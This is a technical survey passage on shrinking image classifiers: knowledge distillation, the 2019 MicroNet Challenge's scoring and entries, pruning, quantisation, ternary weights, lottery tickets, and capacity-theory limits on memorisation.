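Training programs usually cut a random piece, or crop, out of each photograph, so the network gets a different version every time. To save computing, many people run the teacher once per photograph and store its output. The student may then get a crop that shows only grass, paired with the stored output "dog". Beyer and colleagues instead ran the teacher on the same crop the student got. They also blended pairs of photographs, a technique called mixup. No human label fits such a blend well, but the teacher still produces an output for the student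 to match. The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy after different numbers of passes through the training photographs.

| Training | 90 | 300 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, best setting | 76.59% | 78.08% | 78.15% | 76.59% | – |
| Stored teacher outputs | 76.45% | 77.76% | 78.11% | 77.56% | 76.95% |
| Teacher on the same crop | 78.05% | 80.08% | 81.15% | 81.58% | 81.76% |
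| Same crop, blended pictures | 78.00% | 80.30% | 81.54% | 82.18% | 82.31% |

Distillation raises a student's accuracy at a fixed size by 1.5 points after 90 passes through the training data and by 3.4 after 1,200. The best distilled student beats the best label-trained one by 4.2 points. Distilling from stored teacher outputs gives no gain, and long training makes both those students and the label-trained ones worse because they start to memorise the training data.

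Urban and colleagues also stored their teacher's outputs, and their students still improved. But they first saved enough distorted pictures for 160 training passes, then ran the teacher on those same pictures. So storing the outputs seems to do no harm as long as they were computed from the pictures the student sees and there are enough different pictures.

The ImageNet teacher was also trained on more photographs than the student, because its developers started with ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection. The extra photographs alone explain little of the gain, since a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k reached only 78.4%.

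### The capacity gap

The best teacher often doesn't produce the best student. Researchers call this the capacity gap: the teacher's function is too complicated for the student to copy, so a stronger teacher brings no improvement or even makes the student worse. Hinton and colleagues saw a related effect on MNIST. For students with 300 or more units per layer, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well, but with only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly best. At these lower temperatures, classes to which the teacher assigns very low probability have little effect on training, which presumably leaves more of the student's few weights for the distinctions that matter.

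Evidence that stronger teachers produce better students is mixed. Ba and Caruana found that their students kept improving as their teachers did, with little sign of running out of capacity. When Beyer and colleagues replaced their teacher with a more accurate pair of networks, their ResNet-50 student improved at every training length they tried and reached 82.82% accuracy. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) found no difference between students taught by two generations of a large vision model, over five random starts. That is a weak test, though, because the two teachers were almost equally accurate after training on birds of prey.

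Longer training is one remedy. On a dataset of 37 pet breeds, the ResNet-50 student scored 82.75% after 300 passes through the training data and 91.06% after 30,000, about the same as its teacher's 91.03%. An experimenter who stopped at 300 passes could easily have concluded that the student was too small.

Another remedy is an intermediate teacher. In the original version, from 2020, a medium-sized network first learns from the large teacher and then teaches the student. *DAIT* (He, Li and Wu, 2026) uses an intermediate teacher slightly smaller than the student. Its large teacher is a general model trained on pictures and captions. The intermediate teacher, a RegNet, learns to match the large one, with a growing emphasis on the task's labels, and then teaches the student. The table compares this method with no teacher, an ordinary image classifier as teacher, and VL2Lite, which distils directly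 from a picture-and-caption model. All the students had already trained on ImageNet.

| Teacher | ResNet-18, 200 bird species | ResNet-18, aircraft models | MobileNetV2, 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.95% | 50.98% | 64.13% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.43% | 51.94% | 63.48% |
| Picture-and-caption model, direct (VL2Lite) | 71.38% | 55.87% | 71.02% |
| The same kind of model, through RegNet (DAIT) | 79.77% | 67.44% | 79.52% |

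Distillation through the intermediate teacher scores 8 to 12 points higher than direct distillation and about 15 points higher than training without a teacher. A ResNet-18 taught through RegNet on 30% of the bird pictures scored 66.3%, higher than a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher on all of them.

RegNet is smaller than the ResNet-18, so it can't be helping by bridging a gap in size. He and colleagues think RegNet filters out what the general model learned about everything other than birds or aircraft. This is plausible, but their experiments don't include an intermediate teacher trained only on the labels, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the large model.

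### Small encoders from very large models

Since 2025, the teachers have increasingly been general-purpose encoders, networks that turn a picture into a feature vector for a separate step to classify. The student learns to reproduce the feature vectors, so the pictures don't need labels.

Zhu, Suri and colleagues (2026) describe EUPE, a family of small encoders from Meta, in *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder*. They combined three teachers with 0.8 to 1.9 billion parameters into a 1.9-billion-parameter "proxy", then distilled the proxy into students, using about 1.7 billion web pictures as well as ImageNet. They measured ImageNet accuracy by classifying each new photograph according to the labelled training photographs with the most similar feature vectors.

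| EUPE student | Parameters | ImageNet-1k accuracy, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 6 million | 66.3% |
| ViT-S | 21 million | 78.2% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 84.1% |

These parameter counts leave out the stored feature vectors of the labelled photographs, which take up far more space than the smallest encoder. Even with those vectors, ViT-T is no more accurate than AtomNet, which has about a sixth as many parameters and was trained only for ImageNet. EUPE's advantage is that its features also work for other tasks, such as measuring depth or answering questions about a picture.

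The proxy made almost no difference to ImageNet accuracy. Direct distillation from the three teachers gave 84.0%, against 84.1% for the full procedure, although the full procedure did much better at tasks such as matching parts of objects between pictures. Zhu and colleagues also tried a proxy with 7 billion parameters. It beat the smaller proxy on most benchmarks, but its 86-million-parameter student did slightly worse than the smaller proxy's student on the nearest-neighbour test, at 83.9%, and lost about two points at reading text in pictures. They suspect a capacity gap between proxy and student, and suggest trying intermediate teachers.

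*DINOv3* (2025) presents another 7-billion-parameter encoder, which its developers distilled into smaller models. The smallest vision transformer among these, ViT-S, has 21 million parameters. Two groups later froze it and trained a classification head on its features for 512 × 512-pixel images. *CanViT* (2026) reports 81.40% accuracy, and *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports 78.81%. Both used the same encoder, so the 2.6-point difference must come from how each group trained and tested the head. This difference is as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to a teacher.

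*Efficient Few-Shot Learning for Edge AI via Knowledge Distillation on MobileViT* (Tsuyuki, Bensaid and colleagues, 2026) gives a matched comparison of a much smaller encoder, MobileViT-XXS, with 0.96 million parameters, trained with and without a teacher. After training, the encoder had to sort pictures into five new classes from one example of each. On MiniImageNet, the teacher raised its score from 75.1% to 85.1%. The teacher, DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3), had very probably seen pictures of the "new" classes during its own training, so the gain may be inflated. The gain was smaller on most other datasets, and on satellite pictures the student scored 1.6 points lower with the teacher than without.

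### Where distillation stopped helping

Shehu, Flomo and colleagues (2026), in *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers*, tested the limits of distillation with a much smaller student. LiteMed-ViT has 0.234 million parameters, and its usual teacher, a ResNet-18, has 48 times as many. On 28 × 28 pixel medical images, the student identifies blood cells with 95.1% accuracy and types of bowel tissue with 89.2%, 1.2 and 1.5 points below the teacher.

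Shehu and colleagues then tried three teachers that were up to 3.4 points more accurate than the ResNet-18, but none produced a more accurate student. Larger images didn't help the student either. On skin lesions, going from 28 to 224 pixels raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 77.4% to 90.0%, while the student's stayed between 71.7% and 73.6%.

Two of the stronger teachers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, made the student worse at classifying skin lesions. About two thirds of the lesion pictures show ordinary moles, so the training procedure subtracts a fixed correction from the teacher's score for each common class to keep the student from neglecting rare diseases. Both teachers were overconfident: their probabilities were higher than their accuracy justified. Their scores were so extreme that the correction removed too little of the bias towards moles. With ResNet-50 as teacher, the student's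 balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, fell from 51.9% to 42.6%. Rescaling the teacher's scores to match its real accuracy raised the student's balanced accuracy to 49.9%, so the drop came mostly from the teacher's overconfidence and only indirectly from its size.

Shehu and colleagues conclude that the student sets the limit. But they compared the teachers in runs of only 25 passes, and in Beyer and colleagues' experiments on small datasets, students needed thousands of passes to catch up with their teachers. Better teachers might still produce better students in longer runs. Shehu and colleagues also report no results for a LiteMed-ViT trained without a teacher, so the gain from distillation at this size is unknown. Changing the weight on the teacher's part of the loss from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference, so the gain may be small.

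### Fewer parameters, or better training?

Distillation can find better weights for a network, but it doesn't change which functions the network can compute. The ResNet-50 that scored 82.3% has the same layers as the one that scored 78.15%, so the second network could also have reached 82.3%, but training on labels didn't find the weights to do it. Ba and Caruana reached the same conclusion in 2013. Their clearest evidence comes from speech recognition, where the student used no extra data. A shallow network with about 12 million parameters had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the labels and 21.6% when trained to imitate an ensemble. A deep network of the same size had an error rate of 21.9% when trained on the labels.

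Ordinary pretraining can also find good weights. On a set of 102 flower species with only 1,020 training pictures, a ResNet-50 reached 66.4% accuracy when trained from scratch. It reached 96.9% with distillation and 97.5% with pretraining on ImageNet-21k and no teacher.

In practice, though, a teacher can make it possible to train a smaller network successfully. In Urban and colleagues' experiments, a student with one convolutional layer and a million parameters did as well as a label-trained network with 10 million. A student with four convolutional layers and 3.16 million parameters also matched a label-trained network with 10 million. The true reduction in size may be less, since they didn't train the smaller networks on labels alone.

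Better network designs have reduced parameter counts far more than distillation has. Urban and colleagues concluded that a student needs at least 3 to 10 million parameters to do well on CIFAR-10. Two years later, the LEMONADE search found a network with 47,000 parameters that reached 91.1% accuracy, almost matching Urban's best million-parameter student. Another LEMONADE network, with 190,000 parameters, scored 94.5%, higher than Urban's whole ensemble of teachers.

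## The MicroNet Challenge: the smallest network that reaches a fixed accuracy

The 2019 MicroNet Challenge was a contest to build the most efficient network that reached a target accuracy. The winning ImageNet network classified at least 75% of the validation photographs correctly and took up less than 3.6 megabytes. The winning CIFAR-100 network reached at least 80% and took up at most about 240 kilobytes, slightly less than LeNet does at 32 bits per parameter. Entrants could prune and quantise their networks, so a small file did not require a small number of weights.

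### How the contest counted

Researchers from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook organised the MicroNet Challenge for the NeurIPS conference and accepted entries from June to October 2019. The challenge had a language task as well as ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Entrants could train only on the task's own training data. Networks had to classify correctly at least 37,500 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs (75%) or 8,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test pictures (80%). One ImageNet entry failed with 74.962%, 19 photographs too few.

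Each network got a score, and the lowest score won:

score = storage / baseline storage + arithmetic / baseline arithmetic

The ImageNet baseline was a widened MobileNetV2 with 6.9 million parameters and 1.17 billion operations per image. The CIFAR-100 baseline was WideResNet-28-10, with 36.5 million parameters and 10.49 billion operations per image. Each baseline would score 2.

The MicroNet Challenge counted parameters in units of 32 bits, so a value with b bits counted as b/32 of a parameter. A pruned layer also needed a mask, with one bit per weight position to mark which weights were nonzero, and each mask bit counted as 1/32 of a parameter. Entrants who did not quantise anything could still count their values at 16 bits, because the software of the time made quantisation laborious.

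The last convolution in one CIFAR-100 entry illustrates the rule. OSI AI's *MicroNet Challenge*, the code page of a team from the Korean university KAIST, lists this layer with 96 input channels, 136 output channels and 1 × 1 filters, so it has 96 × 136 = 13,056 weights. The table gives its storage in several formats. For the pruned versions, 64% of the weights are assumed to be zero, which is the team's average for the whole network. That leaves 4,700 nonzero weights.

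| Format | Calculation | Storage (32-bit equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, all weights | 13,056 × 32/32 | 13,056 |
| 16 bits, all weights | 13,056 × 16/32 | 6,528 |
| 4 bits, all weights | 13,056 × 4/32 | 1,632 |
| 16 bits, pruned | 4,700 × 16/32 + 13,056/32 | 2,758 |
| Ternary, pruned | 13,056/32 + 4,700/32 + 1 | 556 |

Ternary weights can take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Storing the layer requires its mask, a sign bit for each nonzero weight, and the two numbers, which at 16 bits each count together as one parameter. The ternary layer has as many nonzero weights as the pruned 16-bit layer but takes a fifth of the storage.

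### How small the best entries were

The MicroNet Challenge results list only total scores, but each score puts an upper limit on the network's size. A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences won the ImageNet track with a score of 0.1295. Because the score counts both storage and arithmetic, the network's storage must be below 0.1295 × 6.9 million, or about 894,000 32-bit parameters (3.6 megabytes).

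The same team won on CIFAR-100 with a score of 0.0044, which by the same reasoning means at most 161,000 equivalents. The results also show which three of the 30 entries did the least arithmetic, and this gives a tighter limit. OSI AI's network is one of the three, and arithmetic added 0.0028 to its score. The winner is not among them, so arithmetic must have added at least 0.0028 to its score. That leaves at most about 0.0016 for storage, or about 60,000 equivalents.

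The table compares the winners with entries whose storage is known. HHI-MAL, a team from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, gives both counts for its networks on its code page, *NeurIPS 2019 MicroNet Challenge*. MSUNet-V3, from Michigan State University, has pruned ternary weights and counts as 98,530 equivalents, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms.

| Entry | Accuracy | Weights before pruning | Scored storage (32-bit equivalents) | Size | Score |
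|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Winner | at least 75% | – | below 894,000 | below 3.6 MB | 0.1295 |
| HHI-MAL | 75.03% | 7.8 million | 1.33 million | 5.3 MB | 0.5818 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| Winner | at least 80% | – | at most about 60,000 | about 240 KB | 0.0044 |
| MSUNet-V3 | 80.13% | – | 98,530 | 394 KB | 0.0108 |
| OSI AI | 80.04% | 491,436 | 109,000 | 437 KB | 0.0058 |
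| HHI-MAL | 80.13% | 8.1 million | 430,000 | 1.7 MB | 0.0242 |

The number of weights is 4.5 times the scored storage for OSI AI, 6 times for HHI-MAL's ImageNet network and 19 times for HHI-MAL's CIFAR-100 network. The CIFAR-100 network still has about 770,000 nonzero weights after pruning, more than one would expect from its scored storage.

Ranking the networks by storage alone would also give a different order. MSUNet-V3 takes up less space than OSI AI's network, but its score was almost twice as high because it does about three times as much arithmetic. The scores also depended on the precision at which additions were counted. HHI-MAL's ImageNet score was 0.58 with additions counted at 32 bits, as the organisers required, and would have been 0.41 at 16 bits.

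All the known accuracies are just above the targets. OSI AI's network classified four more pictures correctly than required, but the choice of the 10,000 test pictures makes that count uncertain by about 80 either way. The team trained on all 50,000 training pictures, leaving none for validation, so it presumably tuned its final settings on the test pictures. Some of these networks would probably score below 80% on new pictures.

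### Train well, then prune

Lee, Bae and colleagues (2020) describe in *SIPA* how OSI AI built its network in four stages. The storage figures before pruning are based on 16 bits per weight.

| Stage | Accuracy | Storage (32-bit equivalents) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a design | 73.47% | 238,000 | 0.0150 |
| Better training | 80.47% | 238,000 | 0.0150 |
| Pruning | 80.05% | 103,000 | 0.0061 |
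| Early exit | 80.04% | 109,000 | 0.0058 |

The design uses blocks like EfficientNet's. An automatic search chose the image resolution and the blocks' widths and filter sizes. The network enlarges each picture from 32 × 32 to 63 × 63 pixels by repeating pixels. This adds arithmetic but no information or parameters, and it improved accuracy considerably. Lee and colleagues think that very small networks lose too much information between layers, and that larger feature maps help preserve it.

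The second stage raised accuracy by seven points without adding any weights. The team trained the network for 1,200 passes over the data, using automatically chosen distortions and blended pictures. It also softened the labels, giving the correct class a target of 0.7 and dividing the other 0.3 among the 99 remaining classes.

Most of this gain was needed to reach the target, and the half point above it made pruning possible. Magnitude pruning ranks the weights by absolute value, sets the smallest to zero and trains the rest further to make up for the loss. OSI AI repeated this 11 times, with 600 passes of training each time. The first five rounds each removed 10% of the original weights, the next four 2.5% and the last two 2%, for a total of 64%. The later rounds removed fewer weights because the network became more sensitive as it shrank.

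The team ranked weights across the whole network, which let important layers keep more of their weights. But the typical size of a weight differs between layers, and a direct comparison could remove nearly all the weights from a layer where they are all small. The team therefore rescaled each layer's weights before ranking them. It removed individual weights instead of whole filters because a depthwise layer has only one filter per channel, which makes those filters hard to remove.

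In the last stage, the team added a small classifier partway through the network. If its highest probability is above 0.85, the network outputs that class and skips the remaining layers. About 29% of the pictures exit early. This reduced the average arithmetic but added storage, so it made sense only because the contest scored arithmetic as well as storage.

KAIST AI, which placed second, also combined a compact design with better training and pruning. In *Efficient Model for Image Classification With Regularization Tricks*, Kim, Kim and Yun (2020) replaced the hard labels with labels that reflect how similar the classes are. These labels resemble a distillation teacher's outputs but come from the average features of each class. Their best network scored 0.0054.

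Sparsity alone is a poor guide to a network's size. HHI-MAL removed 90% of its weights and kept about 770,000, while OSI AI removed 64% and kept about 180,000, because it started with a much smaller network. Lee and colleagues note that the 90–95% sparsity often reported for large networks is much harder to reach in small ones, and Schoots and colleagues' pruning experiments are consistent with this.

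### Rounding the weights during training

The usual rule for quantising a weight w to b bits, for b above 1 and a range from −r to r, is

Q(w) = d × round(clip(w) / d), where d = r / (2^(b−1) − 1)

The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With 4 bits and r = 0.7, the spacing d is 0.1 and there are 15 levels, from −0.7 to 0.7. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, and a weight of 0.95 becomes 0.7.

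Rounding a finished network changes every weight slightly, and the errors add up. Quantisation-aware training lets the network adapt to these errors. The program keeps a precise copy of every weight but uses the rounded values to classify the training pictures. It then applies the corrections to the precise copy. One tiny correction may not change the rounded value, but many can move a weight to the next rounded value. When training ends, the program discards the precise copy.

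Pruning and rounding can interfere with each other. *UDC* (Fedorov, Matas and colleagues, 2022) examined one layer with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Pruning had removed all the small weights, so 8 of the 14 nonzero levels were unused. Further training spread the weights over more levels and made the sum of their squares 4.6 times larger. When weights are larger, each training step changes them by a smaller proportion, so learning slows down.

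They solve this by starting the levels at the pruning boundary instead of at zero, so that none falls in the empty region. The squared norm then grew only 2.2-fold, and accuracy improved. They also train in three stages, first with rounding alone, then with gradually increasing pruning, and finally with both at full strength.

In *Compression Space Search*, Shen, Ni and colleagues (2026) got better accuracy from a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 by pruning before quantising than by doing the reverse. A result from Fedorov and colleagues suggests why. They got better networks by ranking the precise weights than by ranking the rounded ones, because rounding makes many weights equal and hides which of them is larger. Shen and colleagues also found that their network lost 0.57 points when they went directly from full precision to 4-bit weights, but only 0.32 when they went to 8 bits first.

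### Ternary weights and entropy coding

HHI-MAL went further and gave most of its layers ternary weights. Marban, Becking and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Sparse & Ternary Neural Networks with Entropy-Constrained Trained Ternarization*, present the method. Each layer has three clusters of weights, one of them at zero. The method assigns a weight w to the cluster value c with the lowest cost:

cost = (w − c)² − λ log₂ P(c)

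P(c) is the share of the layer's weights in that cluster, and λ is a setting. The first term is the rounding error. The second is λ times the number of bits an ideal code would use for a value this common, so the method rounds more weights to common values.

Suppose 80% of a layer's weights are already zero and 10% are in each of the other two clusters, at −0.5 and 0.5. A weight of 0.3 is closer to 0.5 than to 0, with a squared error of 0.04 for 0.5 and 0.09 for 0. But a zero takes 0.32 bits to encode and a 0.5 takes 3.32. If λ is 0.02, the squared error plus λ times the number of bits is 0.096 for zero and 0.106 for 0.5, so the weight becomes zero. A larger λ makes the layer sparser. The method therefore prunes and quantises in one step, and training continues to adjust the remaining values.

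HHI-MAL's ImageNet entry started from EfficientNet-B1 with 78.4% accuracy. The team made most of the convolutions ternary, then pruned the classification head and the side networks that adjust channel strengths, but left their remaining weights unrounded. Together these steps lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, nearly all of the network's margin over the target.

Entropy coding can shrink the file further without changing any weight. It gives short codes to common values and long codes to rare ones. A Huffman code, the best known kind, could write zero as 0, the positive value as 10 and the negative value as 11. With 80% zeros, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits per weight, the same as the contest's mask and sign bits combined. The theoretical limit for these proportions is 0.92 bits, and arithmetic coding, which encodes many values together, gets very close to it.

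In 2016, Han, Mao and Dally combined pruning, quantisation-aware training and Huffman coding in a method called Deep Compression. The contest gave entrants little reason to use Huffman coding, because its rules assumed a plain mask with one bit per position. HHI-MAL later reduced the storage of its CIFAR-100 network from 430,000 equivalents to 230,000. Accuracy and sparsity stayed the same, so the saving must have come mostly from storing the weights more compactly. HHI-MAL also reduced its ImageNet network from 1.33 million to 0.97 million, mainly through higher sparsity, but the network still exceeded the winner's upper limit.

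### What ResNet-50 costs after pruning

One entry was a pruned ResNet-50, a network that normally has about 25.6 million parameters. *Micro-Net-DNW*, by a developer with the username mitchellnw, reports 75.23% accuracy on ImageNet at 90% sparsity, with 2,558,732 parameters left. A dense ResNet-50 reached 76.6% after 90 training passes in Beyer and colleagues' experiments, so removing nine tenths of the weights lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points. But the sparse network was only 0.23 points above the contest's target, which left little room for more pruning.

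The entry's score of 0.8460 is also too low because it leaves out the storage for the mask. The remaining parameters, counted at 16 bits each, come to 1.28 million equivalents. The mask needs one bit for each of 25.6 million positions, which adds another 0.8 million, so the storage should have been about 2.1 million and the score about 0.96. The organisers did not mark this entry as verified. Fedorov and colleagues found the same omission in a published compression method and point out that the mask can take up most of the storage at high sparsity.

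How much the mask costs depends on how it is stored. If p is the share of nonzero weights, entropy coding can bring a layer of N weights down to about

N × (p × b + h(p)) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The first term is the storage needed for the nonzero weights, and h(p) is the storage needed for their positions. A plain mask always takes one bit per position, while h(p) falls towards zero as nonzero weights become rare. The table applies both formats to ResNet-50 with 16-bit weights.

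| Sparsity | Weights left | With a plain mask (32-bit equivalents) | With an ideally compressed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.12 million | 3.36 million | 3.14 million |
| 90% | 2.56 million | 2.08 million | 1.66 million |
| 95% | 1.28 million | 1.44 million | 0.87 million |
| 98% | 0.51 million | 1.06 million | 0.37 million |
| 99% | 0.26 million | 0.93 million | 0.19 million |

Under the contest's rule, even a ResNet-50 at 99% sparsity would need more storage than the winning ImageNet network. Starting from a large network was therefore a disadvantage, however well it could be pruned. With a compressed mask, 95% sparsity would bring the ResNet-50 below the winner's upper limit, but it would also have to keep 75% accuracy.

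### Can a pruned network learn from scratch?

If a pruned network needs so few weights, training all the others first seems wasteful. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a large, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, provided it starts from the same random values it had in the full network. They called this the lottery ticket hypothesis, and such a subnetwork a "winning ticket".

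The usual way to find a small subnetwork that trains well is to train the full network, prune the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original values and train again. A control experiment keeps the same connections but draws new random starting values. If the first version learns well and the second doesn't, the starting values matter as well as the connections.

In *NeurIP2019 MicroNet Challenge 2nd & 3rd Awards*, Tae_bbang (2021), a member of KAIST AI, lists the lottery ticket hypothesis among the team's techniques. OSI AI instead continued from the trained weights after every round of pruning. Lee and colleagues preferred this because restarting from new random values takes much more training and, according to earlier work, gives lower accuracy on difficult datasets. The two teams' scores, 0.0054 and 0.0058, are close, but their networks differ in too many other ways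 to show which method is better.

Fedorov and colleagues also got poor results when they trained sparse, quantised networks from scratch, so they start with all the weights in place. Liberis and colleagues similarly needed pruning to find good small networks.

Finding a lottery ticket usually means training the full network at least once, so the lottery ticket hypothesis does not remove the need for a large network. It is mainly useful for producing compact networks. *Accelerable Lottery Tickets With the Mixed Precision Quantization* (Li, 2023) combined tickets with different precisions for different layers and reduced memory use by up to 14 times compared with full-precision models.

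### Storage and accuracy since the contest

Most later work has done the reverse of the contest, limiting storage and then looking for the highest accuracy. Fedorov and colleagues' program chooses the width, precision and sparsity of every layer together while keeping the compressed size at a set limit. Their networks run on chips that decompress the weights as needed, which ordinary microcontrollers can do only slowly. Their smallest ImageNet network has 64.1% accuracy and takes up 0.49 megabytes compressed, compared with 2.32 megabytes uncompressed.

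*Tiny Machine Learning* (2024) reports that MCUNet, a family of networks for microcontrollers, reaches 71.8% accuracy on a chip with 2 megabytes of permanent storage. The table also includes the quantised networks from the section on small ImageNet models.

| Network | Year | Size | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EtinyNet, 4-bit | 2022 | 0.34 MB | 57.0% |
| UDC, Fedorov and colleagues | 2022 | 0.49 MB | 64.1% |
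| AtomNet | 2025 | 1.02 MB | 66.7% |
| AtomNet | 2025 | 1.93 MB | 73.0% |
| MCUNet, *Tiny Machine Learning* | 2024 | at most 2 MB | 71.8% |
| MicroNet winner | 2019 | below 3.6 MB | at least 75% |
| HHI-MAL, later version | 2020 | 3.9 MB | 75.05% |

AtomNet comes within two points of the contest's target accuracy with little more than half the winner's maximum size. It also meets a limit on working memory that the contest did not impose.

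Newer designs could probably reach 75% with less storage than the winner's upper limit, even without pruning. MobileViTV2-0.75 has 2.9 million parameters and 75.6% accuracy, so at 8 bits per weight it would take up 2.9 megabytes and still reach 75% if rounding lowered its accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. EMO-2M would take up only 2.3 megabytes, but its 75.1% accuracy leaves almost no margin. With 4-bit weights, a network would have to start out much more accurate. The smaller EtinyNet lost 5.2 points at 4 bits, while MobileViTV2-1.0, which would take up about 2.5 megabytes in that format, could lose only 3.1 points and still reach 75%.

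On CIFAR-100, the contest entries still compare well with later compressed networks. Fedorov and colleagues' search found a network of about 0.55 megabytes with 79.2% accuracy, while OSI AI's network is 0.44 megabytes and reaches 80.04%. Shen and colleagues' 2026 program learns by trial and error which compression steps to apply, in what order and how strongly. It cut a MobileNetV2's memory about eightfold, to roughly 280,000 equivalents, with 76.8% accuracy. That is more than twice as many equivalents as OSI AI's network has. But the program is designed mainly to reduce computation, which fell 36-fold, and it starts from standard networks, whereas the best contest teams designed a network for the task before compressing it.

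## What capacity theory says about the minimum size

Capacity theory studies how much a model of a given size can store or represent. It gives firm lower limits on the size of models that memorise arbitrary labels or fit noisy data smoothly, but no such limit for accurately classifying ordinary photographs, whose labels depend on what the pictures show.

### Storing random labels

Suppose someone gives every ImageNet training photograph a random label from the 1,000 classes, and a model has to reproduce the whole list. One label takes log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, so the list takes

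1,281,167 × 9.97 ≈ 12.8 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes.

This limit applies to every design, because a file of B bits has 2^B possible contents and so can describe at most 2^B different models. If B is 100 bits below the required size, fewer than one list in 10^30 has a model that reproduces it.

Allowing some mistakes lowers the limit only a little. A model that gets 90% of the random labels right still needs at least 8.5 bits per photograph, or 1.36 megabytes in all. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) cites an experiment in which large networks exceeded 90% training accuracy on ImageNet with completely random labels.

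A model doesn't have to store real labels one by one. If the label depended only on whether a picture was mostly bright or dark, one threshold would label all 1.3 million photographs. Real classes need far more complicated rules, but each rule still covers many pictures. The 4-bit EtinyNet takes up 0.34 megabytes, or about 2.1 bits per training photograph. By the same counting argument, a model that size could get at most about 30% of a typical list of random labels right. EtinyNet gets 57% of the real labels right on photographs it was not trained on. The random-subspace experiments showed a similar gap on MNIST, where memorising shuffled labels took about 250 times as many degrees of freedom as learning the true ones.

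### Fewer parameters, longer numbers

The counting bound limits the number of bits, while limits on the number of parameters come from the VC dimension. A network design shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some setting of its weights produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the design can shatter. For example, a straight line in a plane can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so its VC dimension is 3. If a design's VC dimension is below N, every set of N points has some labelling that the design can't memorise.

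Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, worked out how this depends on size. Their result covers networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. With W parameters in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between

c × W × L × log(W/L) and C × W × L × log W

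where c and C are fixed constants. Deeper networks can therefore memorise more with the same number of parameters. An older theorem limits the VC dimension to about W² at any depth, so memorising N arbitrary labels takes at least about √N parameters.

A single parameter can store many labels in its digits. Bartlett and colleagues built a network that works like a table. For a million yes-or-no labels, the table has 10,000 rows of 100 labels, and each row is stored as one weight, a binary fraction with 100 digits. The first layer picks out the fraction for the right row, and the later layers strip off its digits one at a time until they reach the right column. By their formula, the network has 13,202 parameters in 503 layers, or about one parameter for every 76 labels. But the fractions still contain a million binary digits, one for each label.

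The points in that example are specially chosen. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) showed that about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can memorise any N points that are not too close together. For ImageNet, √N is about 1,100. The network first turns each photograph into a single value, a weighted sum of its pixel values, with weights chosen so that no two photographs get nearly the same result. It divides the range of these sums into intervals, which for ImageNet would number about 5,100, with 250 photographs in each. For every interval it stores two enormous whole numbers, one made by joining the 250 photographs' sums and the other by joining their labels. To classify a photograph, the network selects the pair for the right interval, reads through the stored sums until one matches, and outputs the label stored in the same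 place.

Each joined label number has about 2,500 bits. Together, the 5,100 of them contain 12.8 million bits, the same as the counting bound.

The figure of 1,100 leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it is much too low for a real network of this kind. Storing two numbers per interval already takes more than 10,000 parameters. The first step also needs a weight for every input value, which means 150,528 weights for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels. Vardi and colleagues assume at most about √N inputs, and these pictures have far more. Their result also requires the points to be well separated, because Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that memorising every set of N points takes at least (N − 1)/2 parameters.

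*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) traces how the known requirement fell. An early construction used two layers and 2N + d parameters, where d is the number of inputs. For ImageNet, that would be about 2.7 million parameters. Deeper networks lowered the requirement to about N^(2/3), or 12,000 for ImageNet, and then to √N.

Vardi and colleagues also proved that a network with fewer parameters always needs more bits in each to shatter the same number of points. A network with W parameters of B bits each can shatter at most about W × B + W × log W points, so shattering N points with only √N parameters takes about √N bits per parameter, again up to logarithmic factors. The table applies the simple counting bound to ImageNet, for networks whose layout is fixed in advance.

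| Bits per parameter | Parameters needed to store 12.8 million bits |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 million |
| 8 | 1.6 million |
| 16 | 798,000 |
| 32 | 399,000 |
| 11,300 | 1,132 |

A parameter in the last row would have about 3,400 decimal digits. Boué's one-parameter formula also stores data in the digits of a parameter, but its sine wave can fit all the data into one number, while a ReLU network needs at least about √N parameters, however many digits each has.

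None of these constructions helps classify new pictures. A new photograph would usually match none of the stored positions, so the lookup network would give no useful answer. Vardi and colleagues also leave open whether ordinary training could find such weights.

### Fitting noisy data smoothly

A lookup network is extremely jagged, since a tiny change to a photograph can change its answer completely. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a smooth fit needs far more parameters. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. For n training points with d input values each, and a model with p parameters, their law of robustness is

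Lipschitz constant ≥ about (ε/σ) × √(n × d / p)

Here σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels, and ε is how far the model's squared training error falls below σ². With p = n parameters, the Lipschitz constant is at least about √d. To keep this constant from growing with d, the model needs about n × d parameters.

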